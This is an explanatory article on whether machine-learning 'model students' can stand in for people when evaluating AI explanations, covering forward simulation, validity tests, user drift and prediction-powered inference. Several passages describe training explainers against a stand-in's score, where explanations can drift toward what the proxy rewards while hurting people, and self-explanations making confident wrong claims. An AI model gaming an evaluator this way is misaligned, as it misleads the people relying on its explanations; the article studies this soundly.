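# Whether model students are valid stand-ins for people who receive explanations

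## What is a model student, and why use one in place of a person?

A model student is a machine-learning model that takes a person's place in a test of explanations. The test comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, and is based on the idea that a good explanation should help its recipient predict or decide something better. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with graduate admissions. An applicant who wants to know what the admissions committee looks for studies earlier applicants' files and the decision on each, then tries to predict the committee's decisions on files she has not seen. Another applicant studies the same files, each with a note from the committee explaining its decision. If he predicts the new decisions more accurately than she does, the notes helped, and the difference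 between their scores measures how much. A note reading "We received far too many applications" would not improve his predictions.

This test doesn't require a human applicant. With an AI system as the committee and a second model as the applicant, it can run entirely on a computer.

The committee in this story is the teacher, whose outputs need explaining. The applicant is the recipient, the person or model that gets an explanation and then has to predict or decide something. Predicting the teacher's output on a given input is called forward simulation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined this task for human participants. A prediction is correct if it matches the teacher's output, even when that output is wrong. If a film-review classifier mistakenly labels a glowing review negative, then "negative" is the correct prediction.

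Decision accuracy instead measures how often the recipient gets the right answer to the task itself, which for that review is "positive". The two scores are easy to confuse when the teacher is usually right. The classifier that Pruthi and colleagues used was right on 93.5% of its test reviews, so a recipient who ignored it and just judged the reviews well would look like an excellent simulator. For their small study with people, they chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

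Three forms of explanation matter here. An attribution scores or highlights parts of the input by their importance to the output. For a review that the teacher calls negative, it might highlight "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". A rationale is an explanation in ordinary language. Asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model might answer no and add that laptops appeared more than two thousand years after his death. (The question comes from the dataset used in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which gave the same test to people and to models.) A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) includes one that begins "Okay, so I need to find the range of the function" and ends with the answer that x⁴ + 4x² + 4 takes every value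 from 4 upwards.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Write $f_T(x)$ for the teacher's output on a case $x$, and $f_S(x)$ for the recipient's prediction of it. Pruthi and colleagues define simulation accuracy as the share of new cases on which the two agree:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The recipient then learns under two conditions. In one it studies a set $\hat{D}$ of inputs with the teacher's outputs. In the other it studies $\hat{E}$, which holds the same inputs and outputs plus an explanation of each. The gain is the difference:

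$$\text{gain} = A(f_{S,\hat{E}},\, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}},\, f_T)$$

In an invented example with 200 new applications, the applicant who studied only the decisions agrees with the committee on 150 (75%). The one who also had the reasons agrees on 164 (82%), a gain of 7 percentage points. If the reasons had been misleading, he might have agreed on only 144 (72%), a gain of −3 points.

This difference is a proxy gain when the recipient is a model and a human gain when the recipients are people. Neither formula includes people's opinions of an explanation, such as whether it seems clear or convincing. An explanation can have high plausibility, meaning that it looks reasonable to people, without making them any better at predicting anything.

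A gain also depends on many things besides the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues first tried their method with human teachers, using film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the key phrases. A student built on BERT, a small, older language model, agreed with the annotators' verdicts on 75.5% of new reviews after training on 600 reviews without highlights, and on 81.5% after training with them, a gain of 6 points. With 1,200 reviews, the gain fell to 2.9 points because the student had learned more from the verdicts alone. When they used a different method to train the same model on 600 reviews, agreement was slightly lower with highlights than without. For this reason, they recommend averaging over a varied set of students.

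### Three kinds of stand-in

"Stand-in" is the general term for a model used in place of a human recipient. The studies use three kinds of stand-in. They differ in what the model receives, when it receives it, and whether the experiment changes the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Stand-in | What it receives | When the explanation arrives | Do its weights change? |
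|---|---|---|---|
| Trained student | The teacher's outputs, with explanations | During training only | Yes |
| Reading agent | A question, with an explanation to help answer it | At test time, and in some designs during training too | In some designs |
| Simulated user | A description of a person or data from people, plus what that person would see | Whenever the person would see it | Only with fine-tuning |

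The students in *Evaluating Explanations* belong to the first kind. Explanations guide their training, but the students never read them the way an applicant reads a note. In one version, training penalises the student when its attention (the weight it puts on each word) strays from the words that the teacher's explanation highlights. In another, the student learns to predict both the teacher's verdict and which words the explanation highlights. At test time, Pruthi and colleagues give the student only the review, because an explanation can reveal the answer.

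A reading agent has the explanation available when it answers. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a small neural network on the same information that a participant in a human study would see, such as a census record with an importance score for each entry. They then test it on new records, again with the scores. One of their tasks is forward simulation. In another, the agent must detect whether the teacher's training data contain a systematic error, so the result measures decision accuracy.

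Other model students need no training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a language model a question, the teacher's reasoning trace and the teacher's answer, and ask it to predict the teacher's answer to a slightly altered version of the question. For example, the original question might include a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the altered one might leave it out. The same language model also makes the prediction without seeing the trace. For each question, the trace scores +1 if it turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.

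Unlike a reading agent, which should answer as well as it can, a simulated user should answer as a particular person or group would, mistakes included. In *PRISM-X* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o receives a real participant's demographics, their description of their own values, and the instructions they wrote for an AI system. It then converses with four models and ranks them. This ranking records a preference and doesn't directly measure accuracy, but researchers can just as easily give a simulated user a test with right and wrong answers.

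Some designs fall between these kinds. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) put explained examples into a language model's prompt, then have it predict new cases without explanations. Like a trained student, the model receives explanations only before the test, but its weights stay fixed and it learns only from the prompt.

### Why researchers replace people

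Money is the usual reason given for using a model student in place of a person, though the wages can be modest. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 crowdworkers for each of their human studies and paid them $2.50 each for an average of 21 minutes. That comes to $200 in wages and 28 hours of people's time per study. Clinicians or lawyers would cost far more. Even with crowdworkers, the team needed ethics approval and several rounds of pilots, and each study compared only four conditions, with 20 people in each. Their agent trains on tabular data without a graphics processor, so a researcher can screen many explanation methods and settings before recruiting anyone.

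The number of examples matters more. Pruthi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal in which people learned from 16 or 32 examples. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, each of 30 crowdworkers saw 60 film reviews, 40 with explanations to learn from and 20 to predict. Their model students learned from up to 8,000 reviews, and from up to 16,000 examples in a question-answering task.

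Small human studies would also probably miss gains as small as those measured in student models. The most effective attributions raised the accuracy of the stronger students by 1.4 to 2.6 points. With 20 test reviews, a single answer changes one person's score by 5 points. If ten people get about 70% of their 200 answers right, the standard error of their combined accuracy is roughly 3 points, which is larger than the gains in the student models.

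Model students are also fast enough for their scores to serve as a reward in training, which human studies can hardly provide. Cetin and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, give a teacher model a problem and its solution and have it write an explanation of how to get from one to the other. A student model reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward rises with the probability that the student then assigns to the correct solution. The reward also includes a term that discourages explanations that merely repeat the solution. Training ran for 125 steps with a batch of 1,024, which makes 128,000 scored explanations. The crowdworkers in Chen and colleagues' study answered 30 questions in 21 minutes. At that pace, 128,000 readings would take about 1,500 hours, and probably longer here because the mathematics and coding problems were selected for being hard.

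The scoring model is a reading agent because its weights do not change while it produces rewards. Cetin and colleagues then fine-tune other models on the finished explanations, and those models are trained students.

Hase and Potts likewise reward a teacher for reasoning traces that help a simulator predict its answers. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe their own behaviour. They call an explanation useful if it helps an external simulator, "a user or a piece of code", predict what the model will do. That definition treats the user and the code as interchangeable. This may be harmless when software does the monitoring, because the software is the intended reader.

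### Where the worry about proxies comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and the concern about stand-ins goes back to their scheme.

- **Application-grounded** evaluation uses real people on the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it. Forward simulation belongs here. So does asking people which of two explanations is better, although that yields a rating and no measure of accuracy.
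- **Functionally-grounded** evaluation involves no people. Some formal property takes their place, for instance how few features a model uses.

They thought the last of these was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model in question, though they also allowed it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical. They listed matching proxies to real applications as an open problem. To address it, they proposed a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, with measured performance in every cell, and admitted that filling it in would be expensive.

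A model student performs a task from the human-grounded level, but no person takes part in the experiment, so by those definitions it is a functional proxy and needs the same validation as any other. It is easier to over-trust than a proxy such as a count of features, because "82% correct at predicting the teacher" reads the same whether a person or a network produced it.

Chen and colleagues intend their agents to inform human studies, not replace them, and Pruthi and colleagues advise checking explanations with the intended users wherever possible. Later work has not always been as careful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses agent models' scores to approximate how useful different types of explanation are to people, citing an "established positive correlation" with human evaluation. It cites Pruthi and colleagues to support using a model as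 a surrogate for human understanding, but their study with people found no significant difference between explanation methods.

If the stand-in and the person differ in what they can use from an explanation, a developer who picks the explanation with the largest proxy gain may pick the wrong one for people. Training the teacher on that gain makes the problem worse, because every update pushes the teacher towards whatever the stand-in responds to, over many thousands of explanations that no person has read.

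Even among models, readers respond differently to the same explanations. Hong and Roth gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger language model, and accuracy at predicting the teacher rose by about 30 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger, which had less room to improve. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five model readers, from Google's small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped the weak readers but hurt the strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Testing only a weak reader would have made the training look successful.

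## What would make a stand-in valid, and how is that tested?

A stand-in can be "valid" in at least five different senses, and a model can meet some but not others. In a hypothetical study, people and a stand-in both predict a teacher's outputs under four conditions. In the last condition, a developer has rewritten explanation A until the stand-in's score went up.

| Condition | People | Human gain | Stand-in | Proxy gain |
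|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | – | 80% | – |
| Random highlights | 60% | 0 | 81% | +1 |
| Explanation A | 66% | +6 | 95% | +15 |
| Explanation A, rewritten for the stand-in | 63% | +3 | 98% | +18 |

- The stand-in matches people's accuracy level. This claim fails, by 20 points without an explanation and by 29 with explanation A.
- It ranks explanations as people's results do. This holds for explanation A and the random highlights. It fails once the rewritten version joins the comparison, because people do better with the original.
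- It reproduces effect sizes. This fails too. A developer who took the proxy gain from explanation A at face value would expect two and a half times the real benefit.
- It separates clearly useful explanations from useless ones. This holds with a cut-off of, say, 10 points. The claim requires neither correct sizes nor the right order among the useful explanations.
- Improving its score improves people's accuracy. This fails, since the rewrite added 3 points to the stand-in's score and took 3 from people's. Anyone who trains a teacher against a stand-in relies on this claim. A correct ranking of existing explanations doesn't establish it, because training produces new ones.

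Conversely, a stand-in that scores 63% whatever it reads would stay within 3 points of people's accuracy in every row, but its score would not show which explanation helps.

The intended use determines which of these claims must hold. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, point out that simulated participants need not resemble people if the research is about AI behaviour, but conclusions about people need evidence that the simulated participants correspond to them. Some uses require none of the five claims. For example, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, test draft questionnaires on simulated participants to find badly worded questions. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content, and the simulated reasoning showed that the answer would depend partly on how well the respondent could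 recognise such content. The question has this flaw even if no human would have given the simulated answers.

### Passing one test and failing another

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) illustrates the difference between getting the direction of an effect right and getting its size right. In the experiment, 522 people rated how accurate political headlines seemed, from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline. Three language models then rated the same headlines, given a description of each participant and any verdict that person had seen. The ratings are of perceived accuracy, not measured accuracy, but the effects can be compared in the same way.

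The verdicts shifted ratings in the same direction in people and in all three models, so all three would have passed a test of direction alone. The verdicts accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings (a measure called partial η²), compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2, 0.1% for Gemma 2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2. Llama's figure is more than fifty times the human one. Part of that excess could come from Llama's ratings varying less for other reasons, because partial η² compares the effect with the remaining variation.

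The evidence is mixed even for what seems the easiest of the five claims, that a stand-in can tell useful explanations from useless ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) reviews a study that used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

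Suppose 20 out of 100 explanation methods help people. At those rates, a stand-in would flag about 16 of the 20 helpful methods and 66 of the other 80. About one in five flagged methods would help, the same share as before screening. This calculation is pessimistic, since the two rates may come from different models and some non-significant human results may reflect small real effects. It still shows why a validation study has to include explanations that don't work.

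A simulated user can also match people on most individual answers and still misestimate how much an explanation helps. For example, it might correctly predict whether a person will answer correctly in 90 of 100 cases with an explanation and 90 of 100 without, when people score 66% with the explanation and 60% without. If all ten errors with the explanation are wrong answers predicted as right, and all ten without it are right answers predicted as wrong, the simulated scores are 76% and 50%, so the estimated gain is 26 points instead of 6. Hullman and colleagues cite a less extreme demonstration, in which 90% accurate labels produced an estimate with roughly 30% bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

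A language model's training data may also include the published study used to test it. A good match with the human results would then partly reflect memory, and would be weak evidence that the model can stand in for people given a new explanation. Hullman and colleagues report that checks for this overlap are rare. The cleanest test uses human results that were unpublished when the model's training ended.

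### Two yardsticks for any comparison

Suppose a stand-in's gains differ from people's by 4 points on average. Whether that is close enough depends on how much the human result would change if someone repeated the study, and on how large the human gains are.

To estimate the first quantity, let 20 people answer 20 questions each in every condition, which gives 400 answers per condition. With accuracies of 60% and 66%, the standard error of the human gain is

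$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400} + \frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{400}} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 points. Two such studies, run identically on fresh participants, would report gains that differ by about 3.8 points on average. Even a stand-in that reproduced the true gain exactly would miss a single study's result by about 2.7 points. (The calculation treats all answers as independent. Answers from one person usually are not, and this can widen or narrow the range depending on the design.)

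Noise also affects rankings. If one explanation is truly 3 points better than another, a study of this size will rank them correctly only about 81% of the time. A stand-in that always ranked such pairs correctly would therefore disagree with the study about one time in five.

The other yardstick is a rule that predicts no gain for any explanation. Its average error is the average size of the changes in people's accuracy, ignoring sign. If four explanations changed accuracy by 6, 3, 2 and −1 points, the rule would be off by 3 points on average, so a stand-in with an average error of 4 would do worse than assuming that explanations have no effect. This rule can't rank explanations, so the equivalent for rankings is a coin toss, which gets half of all pairs right on average.

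In this example the human noise (3.8 points) exceeds the error of the no-effect rule (3 points). Even a second human study would look worse than predicting no effect, so the data could not show that a stand-in reproduces the gains as well as people do. Reducing the expected difference between two human studies to 1 point would take about 5,900 answers per condition, or nearly 300 people answering 20 questions each. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) calculate both figures for simulated reliance on AI answers. They report human noise of 3.5 points and a no-effect error of 4.6 points, which leaves a range of only 1.1 points where a stand-in would beat the no-effect rule without doing better than a second human study.

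Few validation studies account for this noise in people's answers, according to Hullman and colleagues. They describe one exception, a study that built simulated versions of about 1,000 interviewed people and had the real people answer the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The simulations reproduced the original answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did. People's own consistency is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but simulations that score 85% could still make errors that bias the comparison being studied.

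### When the simulated person changes with the explanation

In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone sees an explanation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a simulated experiment is closer to an observational study, in which different kinds of people end up in different conditions. They argue this even though the same description of a person can go into every condition, which appears to match the groups better than random assignment does.

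A short description leaves most of a person unspecified, and a language model fills the gaps from everything in its prompt, including the experimental condition. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks in general terms, it may continue as someone less active. Any difference in satisfaction then reflects both the coach's effect and the difference between the two simulated men. Lin and colleagues call this "user drift".

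Write $L$ for the traits in the prompt, $X$ for all of the person's traits, $A$ for the condition and $Y$ for the response. In a randomised trial, the average response under condition $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid L] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid L)\, dX.$$

In the simulation it is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=a, L] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)\, dX.$$

Only the last factor differs between the trial and the simulation. The mix of people is the same in every condition of the trial, but it can vary by condition in the simulation. The simulated effect therefore equals the true effect plus a bias from comparing different populations, which can make the effect look larger or smaller than it is.

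Here is an invented example of how this could happen with explanations. Suppose engineers predict a teacher correctly 80% of the time and other people do so 60% of the time, whichever of two explanations they read. A technically worded explanation leads the model student to answer as an engineer in 70% of runs, and a plainly worded one in 20%. The simulated scores are then 74% and 64%, so the technical explanation appears to add 10 points, although neither explanation changes anyone's accuracy.

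To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something that the condition could not have changed, known as a negative control outcome. They compare the answers across conditions using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \big|P(Z=z \mid A=1, L) - P(Z=z \mid A=0, L)\big|$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. In the invented case, asking for the person's occupation would give a distance of 0.5. Small samples push the distance above 0 even without drift.

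Lin and colleagues tested six language models, specifying only the simulated person's age and sex. In one experiment, a statement for or against strict border enforcement preceded a survey question on illegal immigration. In two others, a recommendation system praised or criticised a book or a film. Most models gave noticeably different answers about themselves in the two conditions. The two smallest and oldest models changed their answers very little in the film experiment, and Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models infer less about a person from context. If so, using a more capable simulator could make the problem worse.

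Some of the controls are more reliable than others. A statement about national security can't change a respondent's race, but it might change how urgent a real person considers terrorism, which was one of the control questions in the survey. The experiments also weren't run in parallel with people, so they show that the simulated populations diverged but not how far the estimated effects were from the true ones.

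Their remedy is to ask the simulated person for more details, add the same answers to the description in both conditions, and repeat. This often reduced drift, and the estimated effects changed in the early rounds, then levelled off. But in the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status first increased drift in several models, while questions closely related to immigration reduced it. This suggests that a study of explanations should specify what the simulated person knows about the task and about AI before adding more demographics. No list of traits is complete, so some drift can always remain.

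### Combining many simulated answers with a few human ones

There is a way to use a stand-in without assuming that it passes any of the five tests. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a large set of simulated answers and corrects their average with a small set of cases that both people and the stand-in have answered:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j}_{\text{proxy average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{mean human-minus-proxy error}}$$

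Here $\tilde f_j$ is the stand-in's score on case $j$ of the large set, and $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are the person's and the stand-in's scores on case $i$ of the shared set.

Suppose the stand-in averages 95% with explanation A over 10,000 cases. On 100 cases that people also answer, it scores 94% and they score 66%. The mean error, people's score minus the stand-in's, is −28 points, so the estimate for people over all the cases is 95 − 28 = 67%. This is one point above the 66% people scored because the shared cases were slightly harder than usual for the stand-in. If the same calculation gives 60% without an explanation, the explanation improves people's estimated score by 7 points, compared with 15 for the stand-in alone.

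The correction removes the stand-in's bias on average, whatever its source, including user drift. The simulations add precision, and how much they add depends on the correlation $r$ between human and simulated scores across cases.

The best case takes a few lines to derive. With unlimited simulations, the stand-in's true average $\mu_f$ is available exactly. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the stand-in, so that $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the simulations:

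$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda(\mu_f - \bar f)$$

Its variance, where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated scores, is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the optimal weight, $\lambda^* = r\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$. Putting that back in leaves

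$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2(1-r^2)}{n}.$$

A study of $m$ people without simulations has a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{n}{1-r^2}.$$

If each person answers one case, 100 people count as about 110 at $r = 0.3$, 133 at $r = 0.5$ and 278 at $r = 0.8$. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule in which the number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of about $r^2$.

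They also show that if every person answers both with and without the explanation, $r$ has to be the correlation between the human difference and the simulated difference. A stand-in that does well on the questions people find easy and badly on the ones they find hard could have a high $r$ in each condition but no correlation with who benefits from the explanation, in which case it would add nothing to the estimate of the gain.

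In practice, gains have been closer to the bottom of the range. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, an increase of about 13%, which corresponds to an $r$ of roughly 0.35. Another study, with 100 human responses to social surveys, gained up to 14%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses model predictions in a related statistical adjustment and reports that, at best, the gain was comparable to adding nearly 50% more participants.

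Better models may not raise these figures much when the outcome is a single right or wrong answer. Suppose people's chance of answering correctly averages 63% and varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points. A stand-in that predicted this chance exactly in every case would still have an $r$ of only about 0.31, because the remaining variation in answers is luck. It would make 100 people count as about 111.

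*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the unweighted version, which gives the stand-in full weight, can be less precise than the human answers alone. When human and simulated scores vary equally and simulations are plentiful, this happens whenever $r$ is below 0.5. At $r = 0.3$, using the unweighted version with 100 people would be only as precise as using the answers of 71 people alone.

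Researchers have to estimate the optimal weight from the same few human answers, which also reduces precision. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the simulations help only if $r$ exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. That threshold is 0.24 with 20 human answers and 0.10 with 100. Reusing the same answers tends to make confidence intervals too narrow, so researchers should consider estimating the weight on one half of the data and applying it to the other, although this raises the threshold somewhat. Song and colleagues find a similar problem when the human answers used for the correction were also used to train the predictor.

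The most important limit is that a correction may not hold for people or explanations unlike those it was measured on. The people in the shared sample must represent the population of interest. If a stand-in overestimates crowdworkers' scores by 28 points and doctors' scores by 10, a correction based on crowdworkers will underestimate the doctors' scores by 18 points. Running more simulations will make that estimate look more precise without reducing the error. Human answers to a random sample of one method's explanations can correct the estimate for the rest of that method's output, but a correction measured on highlighted words may not hold for written rationales. An explanation method that has not been tested with people therefore has no correction of its own, and if a teacher changes during training, its original correction may no longer hold.

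## Do explanations that train a better student model also train people?

Pruthi and colleagues tested their explanations on models and people. The model students learned most from highlights based on the teacher's attention. People who saw such highlights scored 6 points lower than those who saw random ones, but the groups were so small that the difference may well be due to chance.

### What the model students learned

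For the main experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained a teacher, BERT-base, to label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They then used seven attribution methods to score every word of each review, and the top 10% were highlighted. LIME alters a review many times and fits a linear model to the changes in the teacher's output. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real review. The attention method uses the weights the teacher places on each word. The other four (gradient norm, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and layer conductance) also use the teacher's internal calculations.

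The methods mostly picked different words. Only 15% of LIME's highlights were also attention highlights, and random highlighting would have given 10%.

The highlights entered the students' training in two ways. Attention regularisation adds a penalty to the student's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{exp}}\,\|\,\alpha_{\text{student}})$$

$L_{\text{sim}}$ is the usual penalty for failing to predict the teacher's verdict, $\alpha_{\text{exp}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted words, and $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention. The KL divergence is zero when the two $\alpha$ distributions match and grows as the student's attention shifts to other words. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence counts toward the total loss.

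In multitask learning, the student predicts both the verdict $\hat{y}$ and the highlights $e$:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \theta, \phi)\big]$$

The student uses the same weights $\theta$ for both tasks, so learning to find the highlighted words changes how it represents a review. This can also help it predict the verdict.

The student models were BERT-base, BERT-large, and two versions of the older BiLSTM design, one with attention and one without. Some of the results appear below, as percentage-point changes relative to the same student trained without explanations.

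| Student and training method | Reviews | Accuracy without explanations | Random | LIME | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, attention regularisation | 2,000 | 92.6% | −0.2 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| BERT-base, multitask | 8,000 | 94.9% | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| BERT-large, attention regularisation | 2,000 | 93.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| BERT-large, multitask | 8,000 | 94.5% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
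| BiLSTM without attention, multitask | 4,000 | 71.1% | +4.7 | +6.0 | +7.0 |

Attention highlights raised the BERT students' agreement with the teacher by 1.4 to 2.6 points across all training-set sizes. These gains look small partly because the students already agreed with the teacher on more than 90% of reviews. The largest gain cut disagreement from 7.4% to 4.8% of reviews, or by about a third. The BiLSTM gained 7 points, but random highlights gave it 4.7, so only the other 2.3 depended on which words were highlighted.

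Attention highlights might have an unfair advantage when training corrects the student's attention. But they also did well with multitask learning, even in the BiLSTM that has no attention mechanism.

To see whether the ranking of methods depends on the student, Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of methods that two students rank in the same order and $D$ the number they rank in opposite orders. Over all 21 pairings of the seven student set-ups, the average was 0.52, which means that about 76% of pairs came out in the same order. Changing settings such as the learning rate within one type of student barely affected the ranking ($\tau = 0.95$). The type of student mattered more. With multitask learning, BERT-large and the BiLSTM without attention had a correlation of only 0.28, or 64%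 of pairs in the same order.

So the high rank of attention highlights is not specific to one student model. It is still little evidence about people, because every student learned by adjusting its weights over thousands of reviews. A different method, LIME, came first on two automated measures that involve no student. One measures how much the teacher's output changes when it receives only the highlighted words, and the other how much it changes when it receives everything except them.

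### The test with people

The 30 crowdworkers formed three groups, which learned from reviews highlighted by attention, LIME or random selection. On the 20 test reviews, which had no highlights, the attention group's accuracy was 69%, the LIME group's 68% and the random group's 75%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The published p-values show how precise the study was. A t-test divides a difference by its standard error, and with ten people per group, a p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.55. The 6-point gap between attention and random highlights therefore had a standard error of about 6 / 1.55 = 3.9 points. The same calculation works for the other two comparisons.

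| Comparison | Difference (points) | Reported p-value | Implied standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention minus random | −6 | 0.14 | 3.9 | −14 to +2 |
| LIME minus random | −7 | 0.35 | 7.3 | −22 to +8 |
| Attention minus LIME | +1 | 0.87 | 6.0 | −12 to +14 |

Even with the smallest of these standard errors, the study would need a true difference of about 12 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With the other two, it would need a difference of around 20 points.

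Every group received explanations, so the study could not measure how much explanations helped people. The nearest comparison is between attention highlights and random ones. In the BERT students, attention highlights beat random ones by 2.1 points on average. If the true difference in people is also 2.1 points, a study of this size had about an 8% chance of a significant result, barely above the 5% expected if there were no difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 270 people per group.

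The result is weak evidence against the students' ranking. A 2.1-point advantage for attention is right at the edge of the interval, and the observed gap is two to three times as likely if attention and random highlights are equally useful as it is if attention has that advantage. A few different answers from the crowdworkers could have reversed this result.

Chen and colleagues describe a "significant difference" between the experiment's human and model results, but the human data are too imprecise to show either a difference or a match.

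### Why a bigger study might not settle it

Repeating the test with hundreds of people would fix the noise, but the people and the students would still be doing different things.

One difference is that the crowdworkers had 40 explained reviews to learn from, while the student models had at least 1,000. It isn't obvious whether explanations should help more or less with so little practice. In a question-answering task, Pruthi and colleagues found that explanations added 7.9 points to a student model's score after 250 examples, 2.9 after 4,000 and nothing after 16,000. If people learned like that model, explanations might well produce a large gain after 40 examples. But the crowdworkers could already tell a good review from a bad one, so they mainly had to learn where this teacher goes wrong, and 40 reviews may be too few for that.

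The test reviews differed too. The teacher was wrong on half of the crowdworkers' reviews but on only about 6.5% of the students'.

This makes it hard to say how large a gain in the human study would match the students' gain. If the students' 2.1-point advantage came entirely from reproducing more of the teacher's mistakes, they would be matching an extra 32% of those mistakes, which would be worth about 16 points on a test where half the cases are mistakes. If the advantage came entirely from reviews that the teacher got right, it would be worth about 1 point on the same test. The crowdworkers' results are hard to reconcile with a 16-point gain but quite compatible with a 1-point gain. Scoring the trained students on the crowdworkers' mix of reviews would show which figure applies, and it would take very little work.

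People may also have been judging whether each review was positive instead of predicting the teacher. The crowdworkers scored well above the 50% that perfect judges of sentiment would get on this test, but they could have done so without learning about the teacher, because the reviews that fool a classifier are often ambiguous and people may misread them in the same way. Without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell whether the crowdworkers learned about the teacher or just misread the same reviews. Language models show a similar pattern. In Poché and colleagues' tests, the models' predictions for IMDb reviews matched the true sentiment nearly 100% of the time, whatever explanations the prompt contained.

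### Training the explainer through the student

If a student's gain measures the quality of an explanation, a developer can also try to maximise that gain. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) did this for highlights in *Learning to Scaffold*.

Their teacher for film reviews was a small model called ELECTRA with 48 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights over the words. The explainer combines the heads' scores into a single set of highlights, and the only thing it learns is how much each head should count. The teacher itself stays fixed. Training solves two nested problems:

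$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), T(x)) + \beta\, L_{\text{expl}}(E_S(x), E_\phi(x))\big]$$

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{held-out}}\big[L_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), T(x))\big]$$

In the first line, the student $S_\theta$ learns to match the outputs of the teacher $T$ and to make its own highlights, $E_S$, match the explainer's, $E_\phi$. In the second line, the explainer's weights $\phi$ change so that the resulting student better predicts the teacher's outputs on other reviews. This line has no term for explanations, so the highlights affect it only through what the student has learned from them.

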